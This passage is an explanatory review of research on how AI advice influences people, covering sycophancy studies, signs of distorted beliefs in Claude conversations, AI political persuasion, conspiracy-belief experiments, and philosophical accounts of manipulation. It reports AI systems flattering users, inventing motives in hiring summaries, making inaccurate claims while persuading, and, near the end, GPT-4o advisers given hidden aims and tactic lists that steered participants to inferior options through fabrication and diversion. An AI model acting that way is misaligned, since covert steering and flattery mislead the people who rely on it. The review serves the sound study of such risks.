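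The 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest seemed to tire of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the recommended option 56.7% of the time early on but 41.4% of the time later, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Among similar participants whose adviser sometimes gave no advice, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The later difference between the two groups is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). Everyone else was, if anything, slightly more likely to accept advice from the adviser that always gave it.

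Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing their own judgement against a second opinion. These participants reported less mental effort when the adviser sometimes gave no advice. The gaps in the advice raised acceptance on the last two decisions by 15 percentage points, but the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only about 2 of those points.

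The session took about 15 minutes, so it can't show what happens over weeks. If confident users tire of advice at work, each exposure would shift their views less than the last, and their views would level off early. But people can reject advice and still be affected by it. When the algorithm disagreed with them about the faces, Glickman and Sharot's participants kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time, but their judgement still drifted.

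### Agreement with the user

When a chatbot agrees with its users, the view it expresses moves with theirs. Suppose it always scores a candidate 2 points above the score given by a manager who likes the candidate, and 2 points below the score given by one who doesn't. The gap never closes, so a 5% shift per exposure moves the two managers' scores 0.1 points in opposite directions each time. With a 20% return, they would level off half a point from where they started. Agreement should therefore push users' views apart, whereas the fixed lean considered so far should bring them closer together.

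*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in March 2026) studied advice about conflicts with other people. Participants who used a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than those who used a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model's answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. If the extra trust brings users back, sycophancy would increase both the number of exposures and the effect of each one.

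The main comparison was between a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic model, so the non-sycophantic model may have made people more conciliatory rather than the sycophantic one making them less so. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included decisions made without AI. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with a chatbot for about three minutes.

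The chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the points it raised supported the user's inclination. Without the chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat, they were about 0.81 apart, so the chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers, mostly in the social and computer sciences, to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, and 82.3% of them expected it to widen the gap.

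The ordinary chatbot narrowed the differences between people's choices. When the researchers told it to be more supportive, 77% of its points favoured the user's inclination, and people's choices ended up almost as far apart as they were without AI.

The ordinary chatbot probably made participants' choices more similar because it also supplied facts and counterarguments. Choices converged more when it gave more of either, and participants became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. They may also have expected some flattery and allowed for it. Choices converged less among people who used AI less than once a week, and so had less practice at allowing for flattery.

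The models in the two studies had different information. In the decision tasks, the opening message described the problem, so the chatbot could point out things the user had missed. Someone who asks about a quarrel describes it from their own side, which leaves a model with little basis for disagreeing. People may also care more about being right in a quarrel than in an unfamiliar puzzle. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that chatbots told to strengthen people's political views failed to do so, which suggests that a chatbot's agreement can have a fairly weak effect even on subjects people care about.

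Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their chatbot was unusually restrained by sending the same opening messages to 102 other models. Every one gave more supporting than opposing points, and the models had not become more sycophantic since 2024. Participants found the more supportive version of the chatbot slightly less useful and were slightly less keen to use it again. Together with the results of Cheng, Lee and colleagues, this suggests that people like some agreement but not an unlimited amount.

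People who start on opposite sides can end up closer because both moved towards the chatbot's own view, so the narrowing doesn't prove that the advice was good. The investment and giving tasks have no right answer to check that view against.

### Signs of distortion in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the full results of the analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for signs that distortion had happened, as well as the risk of it. Signs of a distorted belief, such as a user adopting a false belief, appeared in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100). Signs of a distorted action, such as a user regretting something they had done, appeared in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). In a typical case of distorted action, a user sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then said it didn't sound like them.

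In conversations that risked distorting beliefs, Claude most often confirmed something the user already suspected, and seldom invented facts. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. A user might suspect that a colleague was watching them, hear from Claude that this was certain, and then come to suspect neighbours and the police too. We would expect this pattern if the chatbot kept taking a stronger view than the user's.

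But nobody can tell from the logs what these users would have believed without Claude, and Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow anyone's beliefs over months. The rates could be too low because people who regret a message may never return to say so, or too high because the model that labelled the conversations may have made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000, it would produce about 750 false cases, slightly more than the roughly 720 cases on which the rate for distorted beliefs is based.

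Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, but it may also be that different people started leaving ratings or that users became more willing to discuss personal problems. Users rated the risky conversations above average. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted a distorted belief, but below-average ratings to those in which they had acted on bad advice, presumably because only the users who acted on bad advice had noticed that something was wrong.

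A trial could separate these explanations by randomly varying how readily an assistant agrees with its users, then asking them about the same beliefs every month.

### Why a shared shift matters more

A shift too small to matter for one person can matter a great deal if thousands of people share it. Suppose a typical manager scores a candidate 1 point too high or too low, and different managers' errors are unrelated. If n managers score the same candidate, the high scores partly cancel the low ones, and their average is typically off by 1 ÷ √n points. But if they all use software that raises every score by 0.2 points, averaging doesn't reduce that shift.

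| Number of managers | Typical error of the average from unrelated mistakes | Shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The shift is a fifth of the ordinary error in one manager's judgement, which makes it almost impossible to notice. Averaging across 1,000 managers cancels most of the ordinary error but not the shift, which is then six times as large as the error that remains.

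Shared influence can also raise a candidate's chance of getting no interviews. If ten firms decide independently and each has an even chance of interviewing a candidate, the chance that none does is about 1 in 1,000. Suppose instead that all ten read the same summary, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. If the firms respond to it as strongly as the analysts did to their agent, each has an 86% chance of interviewing the candidate after a favourable summary and a 14% chance after an unfavourable one. Each firm still interviews half of such candidates, but the chance of getting no interview anywhere rises to about 11%, because an unfavourable summary counts against the candidate at all ten firms. Real firms use different software, which would lower this figure, though the analysts' agent made nearly the same choices every time when nobody assigned it a lean.

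The arithmetic is similar for the 1-point shift in political opinion, which is 10,000 people in an electorate of a million. If they changed sides at random, the changes would mostly cancel and typically leave one side about 100 votes better off, but if they all moved the same way, that side would gain 10,000. The chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested would not have produced such a gain, because it argued against both supporters and opponents, pushing them in opposite directions. Anyone trying to win a vote would have it argue the same side to everyone.

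A shared shift can also correct a shared mistake. If most managers score people with short jobs too low, software that raises all those scores by 0.2 points makes the average fairer. Averaging more managers' scores would not have corrected the mistake.

Shared shifts should also be easier to find than scattered errors. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could send chatbots the same prompts repeatedly and check whether the answers become more political. An auditor could give recruiting software two records that differ only in the short jobs and compare the summaries. The comparison would show any slant in the summaries, but not how much that slant had changed the judgement of the managers who read them every day.

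## Whether the information or its presentation does the persuading

The hiring summary mentions a true fact, the four steady years with one employer, and presents the two short jobs as a search for wider responsibility. An employer would probably be glad if the fact raised the manager's score and worried if the presentation did, but the score alone can't show which of them raised it.

Researchers can test whether the information or its presentation persuades people by keeping the facts and changing the presentation, or by removing the facts and keeping the presentation. The average scores in this example are invented.

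| | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fact | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| With the fact | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Removing the story from the full summary lowers the score by 1.4 points, and removing the fact lowers it by 1.6. These drops total 3.0 points, more than the 2.0 the whole summary added, because the story is more convincing when a fact supports it. The presentation may therefore have contributed to an effect even if the effect mostly disappears without the facts, so a researcher needs to test both removals.

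### Removing the facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested both the information and its presentation with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it. A language model restated the belief in a standard form, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed the belief with GPT-4, which argued against it, and rated their certainty again. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used several versions of the conversation.

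| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 told to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the original. Of the people who first thought their theory more likely true than false, 16.5% came to think it more likely false after the original conversation, compared with 5.7% when GPT-4 gave no evidence.

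The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so it could have missed a modest difference due to presentation. However, Costello and colleagues estimate at least a 97% chance that each of the other versions kept half or more of the original effect.

In the second experiment, 903 people talked to the newer GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the usual conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. If belief would also have fallen by 1.4 points in the first experiment without any argument, the version without evidence had about a quarter of the usual conversation's effect, since (3.8 − 1.4) ÷ (10.9 − 1.4) ≈ 0.25. This estimate is rough because the experiments used different models and participants.

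That remaining quarter doesn't measure presentation alone, because GPT-4 still called the theory false and replaced the evidence with far more stories and analogies than in the original conversation. The comparison is therefore between evidence and stories, and someone who asks for proof and gets an anecdote may become more suspicious. Still, the result is good evidence that storytelling doesn't explain why these conversations work.

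To persuade someone, the facts probably need to answer that person's own reasons. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. People who discussed their theory with a model ended up believing it less than a control group, some of whom had read a fact sheet about the attack. But back-and-forth seems to matter less than relevance. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, a single message written for the participant had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

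Respect for AI doesn't seem to explain the effect either. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversations still worked well on people with fairly little trust in it. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which covers an experiment with 955 people, reports that the conversations work even when people think the AI is human.

### More claims and less accuracy

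Most of the evidence about a popular conspiracy theory supports one side, whereas both sides of an ordinary political dispute can usually cite facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied such disputes in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*. In their experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions.

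The researchers randomly assigned a strategy to each conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. None of the other strategies, including storytelling, did as well. Two did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, respectful conversation. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

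The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call *information density*. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when it concentrated on information, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under the other strategies. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. If we round these figures to 25 and 10, a listener heard about 16 accurate claims instead of 8, but also about 9 or 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

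The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works.

### AI against expert persuaders

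If the amount of information matters this much, a language model has an obvious advantage over a person, who has to remember facts and type them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved political opinion relative to a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

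| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. Some later spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but were not reliably more persuasive.

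When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its average reply fell from 294 words to 55, and it had to wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the AI's arguments were fell nearly twice as far as their ratings of how well it understood them.

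This supports the view that information gives AI its advantage, but the limit changed the presentation too. Long replies that arrive instantly may impress people, or leave them less time to think of objections. Opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, so if the AI had simply overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

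Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why more claims persuade people, which makes it harder to credit the information itself. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. The claims would then persuade through presentation, even though each one is a piece of information. Participants were poor at judging the content, since whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

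A researcher could test whether the quantity of information persuades people by adding true but irrelevant facts to a fixed set of good arguments. In the conspiracy experiment, the conversations with short replies contained a third fewer claims but reduced belief no less, which hints that quantity may not be what persuades people, at least on that subject.

The AI also had an advantage when participants decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. About four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision.

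All of this required people to read a lot of argument, unlike the covert remarks in the eight-week experiment.

### What a political lean changed in the text

It is less clear how much information matters when a decision depends on priorities. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), 299 American Democrats and Republicans each acted as a city's mayor and divided money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and then submitted a final one. Hidden instructions made the model lean liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a control group used a neutral version.

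The table shows how the two groups whose model leaned against their own party changed their budgets, in percentage points of the total.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Each group moved about 8% of the money towards the other party's priorities. Only half of these changes differed reliably from those of people who used the neutral model: funding for education in both groups, for veterans among Democrats and for public safety among Republicans.

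Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the conversations. The labels showed no reliable difference in the persuasion techniques the three versions used. All three often appealed to values or authority, oversimplified consequences and repeated themselves. But the conservative version emphasised security and safety more, and mentioned the sacrifices veterans had made, while the liberal version emphasised fairness and equality more.

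The framing seems to have done the persuading, but the experiment can't establish that. The researchers randomised the model's political lean and let it write freely, so its framing, facts and recommendations all changed together. A model that recommends more money for the police will naturally mention safety. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, and some of them may have just taken its advice. To isolate framing, the researchers would have had to give everyone the same facts and recommended budget, and vary only the reasons.

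Framing can probably influence people more here than in an argument about a conspiracy theory, because facts alone can't settle how much a mayor should value safety compared with education. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem similarly left room for the wording to affect people's choices.

About 54% of the participants with a biased model recognised the bias, and they seem to have been influenced about as much as those who didn't. The groups were small, though, so noticing the bias could have reduced its influence a little.

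### Learning from a chatbot and from a search engine

People's opinions also change when nobody is trying to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 people in Britain to rate how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants then researched two of the four subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again.

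Doing research made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount with either tool. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the others. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found that Americans learned roughly as much from ChatGPT as from Google when they looked up crime rates and vaccine safety.

After researching a subject, participants also agreed more with progressive views on it and less with conservative ones, and the shift was about the same size whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Without the search group, the researchers could easily have mistaken this shift for the effect of a biased chatbot. The web pages may have been biased, but the chatbot added no detectable bias.

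In a further experiment, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user, and neither instruction made a detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the large effects in the persuasion experiments. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so it may have moved some people towards the truth and others away from it without changing the average. People looking up facts may also give a model less opportunity to argue than people who have agreed to discuss a single proposal.

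The comparison is also becoming dated. The chatbots in these experiments mostly answered using only their training, whereas newer ones search the web, and many search engines now put an AI summary above their results.

### How far should the reader have moved?

A search engine is a useful comparison, but people can also misread search results. A stricter standard is an ideal user, who changes their mind exactly as far as the information warrants. If the likelihoods in the "recruited upwards" story are right, for example, an ideal user would move to 75%. Someone who stopped at 60% would be underusing the information, and someone who went to 90% would be overweighting it.

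Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, developed a version of this standard for people who choose between their own answer and an AI's. When the two answers differ, their version separates the person's losses into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

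Suppose a manager and the recruiting software disagree about whether to interview each of 100 candidates, and we know who would have done well. The software is right about 80% of the 60 candidates with ordinary careers, but only 30% of the 40 with unusual careers. Because the decision is yes or no, the manager is right whenever the software is wrong.

| Who decides | Ordinary careers: follows software | Unusual careers: follows software | Right decisions |
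|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 |
| Software alone | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 |
| Ideal user | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 |
| Ideal user who must follow it 80 times | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 68 |
| Actual manager | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 56 |

The ideal user follows the software only for ordinary careers, and gets 48 of those and 28 of the unusual ones right. That is 16 more than the software gets right alone, so 16 is the most that combining the two can add. Guo and colleagues measure both losses as shares of this possible gain:

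reliance loss = (76 − 68) ÷ 16 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (68 − 56) ÷ 16 = 0.75.

The losses add up to more than 1 because the manager does worse than the software would alone.

This manager needs to learn that the software is bad at judging unusual careers. Advice to trust it less in general could make the manager's decisions worse. The manager follows the software 80 times, while the ideal user follows it 60 times. If the manager instead followed it for 60% of each group, the reliance loss would disappear, but the discrimination loss would double to 1.5 and the number of right decisions would fall from 56 to 52.

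The same distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help, and suggested that explanations had failed to improve the results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. Signal detection makes a similar separation, but this method also shows how much each kind of mistake reduces performance.

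### When there is no correct answer

The calculation needs an agreed score for every decision, which an employer rarely has for rejected candidates. It also needs the manager's own answer before the software gives one, and asking for that answer may change how the manager responds to the summary.

Waiting for results or running an experiment can sometimes solve those problems, but neither helps when several options are defensible. The analysts who advised the farming cooperative could justify measuring either yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. If both choices get the same score, analysts who always follow the agent score the same as those who always ignore it, so the benchmark would give the same result for a flip rate of 72 points as for a flip rate of zero.

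Someone could score one option higher, for instance by deciding that the cooperative ought to care about costs. The benchmark would then measure how often the analysts should have followed the agent, but only because that person had already answered the question the analysts were arguing about.

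## Telling legitimate use of information from manipulation

A benchmark can show that a manager followed the software too often, but not whether the software influenced the manager fairly. Suppose the manager learns that the vendor told the model to bring out every candidate's strengths. The 7 may still be the right score, but the manager now has a complaint either way. Philosophers would ask whether the summary persuaded or manipulated the manager, and they disagree about how the two differ.

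### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence over another person's decision. They base this definition on what persuasion and coercion have in common, which is that people know they are being influenced. For example, the head of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late could argue that they would earn more commission or threaten to fire them. In both cases the staff know what she is doing and decide with that in mind. Because people can weigh an influence they know about against everything else, Susser and colleagues conclude that only an influence people are unaware of can take away their control over a decision.

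Hidden influence doesn't have to involve a falsehood or lead to a worse decision. Susser and colleagues give the example of a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who know the person worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol, which they know the person will probably see. The articles are true and the person stays sober, but Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because the friends hid their plan.

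The philosopher Anne Barnhill offers a counterexample in which nothing is hidden. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. Janice feels guilty and cancels. Even if she knows exactly what her father is doing, it still looks like manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that the influence was coercion if someone in her position couldn't resist it, and that otherwise she was moved by a bad reason. Their reply is consistent, but neither description fits very well. Janice could still have gone to New York, so "coerced" seems too strong, and "a bad reason" leaves out her father's part.

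A second objection is that "hidden" is hard to define. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts shocking pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to get people to drink instead of smoke, because that would violate an assumption people normally rely on.

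This helps with the hiring summary, where a manager assumes that everything comes from the record and an invented motive makes that assumption false. But for Susser and colleagues, manipulation also requires someone to intend the hiding, and nobody intended the model to make up a motive. The vendor's secret instruction fits their definition better.

### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that the wrong of manipulation lies in what the influencer is trying to do. In his account, beliefs should ideally be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person further from these ideals. For example, if Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, some sadness suits the situation. But Paul dislikes Mary and tries to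 make Peter angry with her. Paul acts manipulatively even if everything he tells Peter is true.

Whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals. Noggle compares this with lying, which depends on what the speaker believes, and argues that people need to be able to tell when they are breaking a rule against manipulation. The same technique can therefore be fair or unfair. For example, describing starving children vividly is fair if the speaker thinks the listener cares too little about them.

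The philosopher Gillian Brock offers the counterexample of an advertiser who uses emotional images to sell a product they sincerely believe in. Noggle accepts that this advertiser doesn't manipulate anyone, just as a person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat doesn't lie. The advertising may still be wrong for another reason. Noggle says the same of a sincere racist who stirs up fear, and adds that sincere racism might be even worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to be racist.

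Noggle's account is therefore more useful for judging an influencer than for protecting the audience. Under it, a vendor who sincerely believes that most managers undervalue candidates who have held short jobs could slant every summary without manipulating anyone.

### Bypassing deliberation

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He gives two reasons to object to manipulation: it fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and it can lead them to choose what benefits the manipulator instead of what benefits them.

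Sunstein defines manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage a person's deliberation, and the word "sufficiently" causes a problem. He allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. But Susser and colleagues point out that if tricking the kidnapper is justified, the trick presumably engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as it should have, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation.

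Sunstein's *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to other critics, separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and from when it might be justified. One could then set the required amount of deliberation before asking whether a particular trick is justified, but someone still has to choose the amount. Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect its victim's capacity for deliberative choice. This definition drops "sufficiently", but people can also disagree about what respect requires.

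A hiring summary is hard to judge by this standard. It engages the manager's deliberation more than a green or red mark does because it gives a reason to consider, but that reason also makes further thought seem unnecessary.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. Under that requirement, a salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through the appeal, even though the salesman would have treated an unsuspecting buyer the same way. Klenk thinks the requirement wrongly makes manipulation depend on the buyer rather than the salesman, and that it suggests victims should have been more alert. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they use "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They can therefore criticise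 the salesman's method even when it fails.

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan very carefully.

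The hardest case for this account comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters sound arguments, but only because sound arguments win votes. The voters get good reasons and can check them, so they seem to have little to complain about. Klenk still counts this as manipulation, because the politician cares only about whether the method works. This verdict is easier to accept because Klenk thinks manipulation isn't wrong in itself and is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with young children. But it makes the category of manipulation very broad, and Klenk acknowledges the risk of calling too many generative AI systems manipulative.

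### Can a model without intentions manipulate?

Whether a language model has intentions is disputed. If it has none, it can't act manipulatively on Noggle's account, and on the account of Susser and colleagues, someone else must have intended the influence to be hidden. A company that gives a model secret instructions can meet either condition by using the model as its tool. Neither condition is met when the model invents a motive that nobody asked for.

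Klenk's account of manipulation replaces intention with function. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel functions to keep customers, which explains its design even if no designer wanted to trap anyone. Similarly, a video site's recommendations exist to keep people watching, whether or not a video gives them a reason to watch it.

The implications for language models are less clear. Developers adjust them towards answers people prefer, and people may prefer an answer because it gives good reasons or because it flatters them. Klenk suggests comparing the method used with the one that someone trying to reveal reasons would have chosen. A summary written to reveal reasons would have included the fact that the record doesn't explain either departure, so the actual summary does badly in this comparison.

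Intention seems to matter more for assigning blame than for protecting people. The manager is equally misled whether a vendor planned the slant or it came from the model's training text, but nobody tried to mislead them in the second case.

### Four practical tests

Each account suggests something to check about a particular text.

- *Is the text true and complete enough?* This comes from Noggle's ideals for beliefs. No text is complete, so the useful question is whether adding an omitted fact would change the reader's judgement. Noggle's example is a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation pays for salaries and other overheads.
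- *Would the reader accept the influence once someone explained it?* This comes from the hidden-influence account. It is best to ask before the person reads the text, because people who have already changed their minds tend to approve of whatever changed them.
- *Can the reader name and weigh the alternatives?* This reflects Sunstein's concern with deliberation. Repeating the text's own reasons isn't enough, and the reader should also be able to give the best case for the option they rejected.
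- *Would the text move the reader less if it were wrong?* This is close to Klenk's concern, because a method that reveals reasons should work less well when the reasons are bad.

Researchers can put a number on the fourth test by giving a sound text to some readers and a faulty one to others:

protection = shift from the sound text − shift from the faulty text.

Suppose a summary with a true motive raises scores by 2.0 points and one with a false motive raises them by 1.9. The protection is the difference, only 0.1 points. If managers called a former employer before scoring, the false motive might raise scores by just 0.5 points, and the protection would be 1.5. The summaries are the same in both situations, so the test's result depends on the reader's circumstances as well as the text.

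In the political persuasion experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as those with fewer, so even an honest adviser could fail the fourth test. Failing it therefore doesn't show that anyone manipulated the reader. The table shows how all four tests apply to different kinds of text.

| | True and complete enough | Accepted once explained | Alternatives weighed | Weaker if wrong |
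|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring summary | No, the motive is invented | Probably not | Only if the manager thinks of another story | Only if someone checks the motive |
| Honest one-sided argument | True but incomplete | Depends on whether the reader knows it is one-sided | Possible for an expert | Probably, if the reader can check it |
| Favourably framed product summary | Often true but incomplete | Probably not | Possible if the shopper opens the reviews | Not from the summary alone |
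| Adviser with a hidden aim | Incomplete and sometimes false | No | Possible, but often not enough | No sign of it |

The hiring summary does badly on every test, but it seems to qualify clearly as manipulation under only one of the four accounts, Klenk's. "Misleading" is probably a better word, because it describes a fault in the text rather than in anyone's motives.

It is harder to judge whether an honest one-sided argument is manipulative. A barrister's closing speech is acceptable partly because the jury knows the barrister's job is to argue for one side, and will hear the other side too. The analysts whose agent argued honestly for an option chosen by a coin flip didn't know that this was the agent's job, and they didn't hear the other side. They could check its arguments, but they might have given them less weight if they had known about the coin flip.

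The product summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A shopper who reads that a tablet is light and fast would probably feel misled on learning that the reviewer returned it. Shoppers can usually reach the original reviews in one click, so the product summary is easier to correct than the hiring summary, where readers can neither confirm nor rule out the motive from the record.

### An adviser with a hidden aim

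The biased advisers in the 233-participant experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026 would probably be unacceptable under all four accounts. An early version of the paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), explains how the researchers built these advisers from GPT-4o. For purchases, the three inferior options were a product that didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed it. Each conversation lasted at least ten turns.

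Two of the three advisers had hidden instructions under which they earned 100 points for leading the participant to one particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior option, and nothing for the best one. One of the two also had a list of manipulation tactics. The third adviser was neutral and had instructions to serve the participant's interests. All three had the participant's personality profile.

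Nonalgorithmic gives the main result as a 5- to 8-fold increase in the odds of preferring an inferior option. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reports that people chose the inferior options "five to eight times more often", which confuses odds with frequency. In the preprint, participants switched to an inferior option in 42.3% of emotional cases with the adviser that had only the hidden aim, and in 12.8% with the neutral one. The odds of switching were 5 times as high (0.423 ÷ 0.577, compared with 0.128 ÷ 0.872), but participants switched only 3.3 times as often.

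The list of tactics didn't reliably make the advice more harmful. The adviser with the list seldom made things up. In the financial scenarios, 3.9% of its replies used fabricated information and 23.1% used diversion. Diversion resembles Noggle's red herrings, which can be true and still mislead people. A rule that banned only false statements would have missed most of what this adviser did.

Most participants called the biased advisers helpful, but some became suspicious. When the advice was about purchases, 13.2% and 28.9% of participants mentioned possible ulterior motives in the two biased advisers. When it was about emotional problems, 8.1% and 9.7% did. The true shares could be higher, because the researchers didn't ask about motives.

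Participants could see all four options throughout, so they could easily name the alternatives, but many still moved towards a worse option. This suggests that people also need to hear a case for the alternatives from someone other than the adviser.

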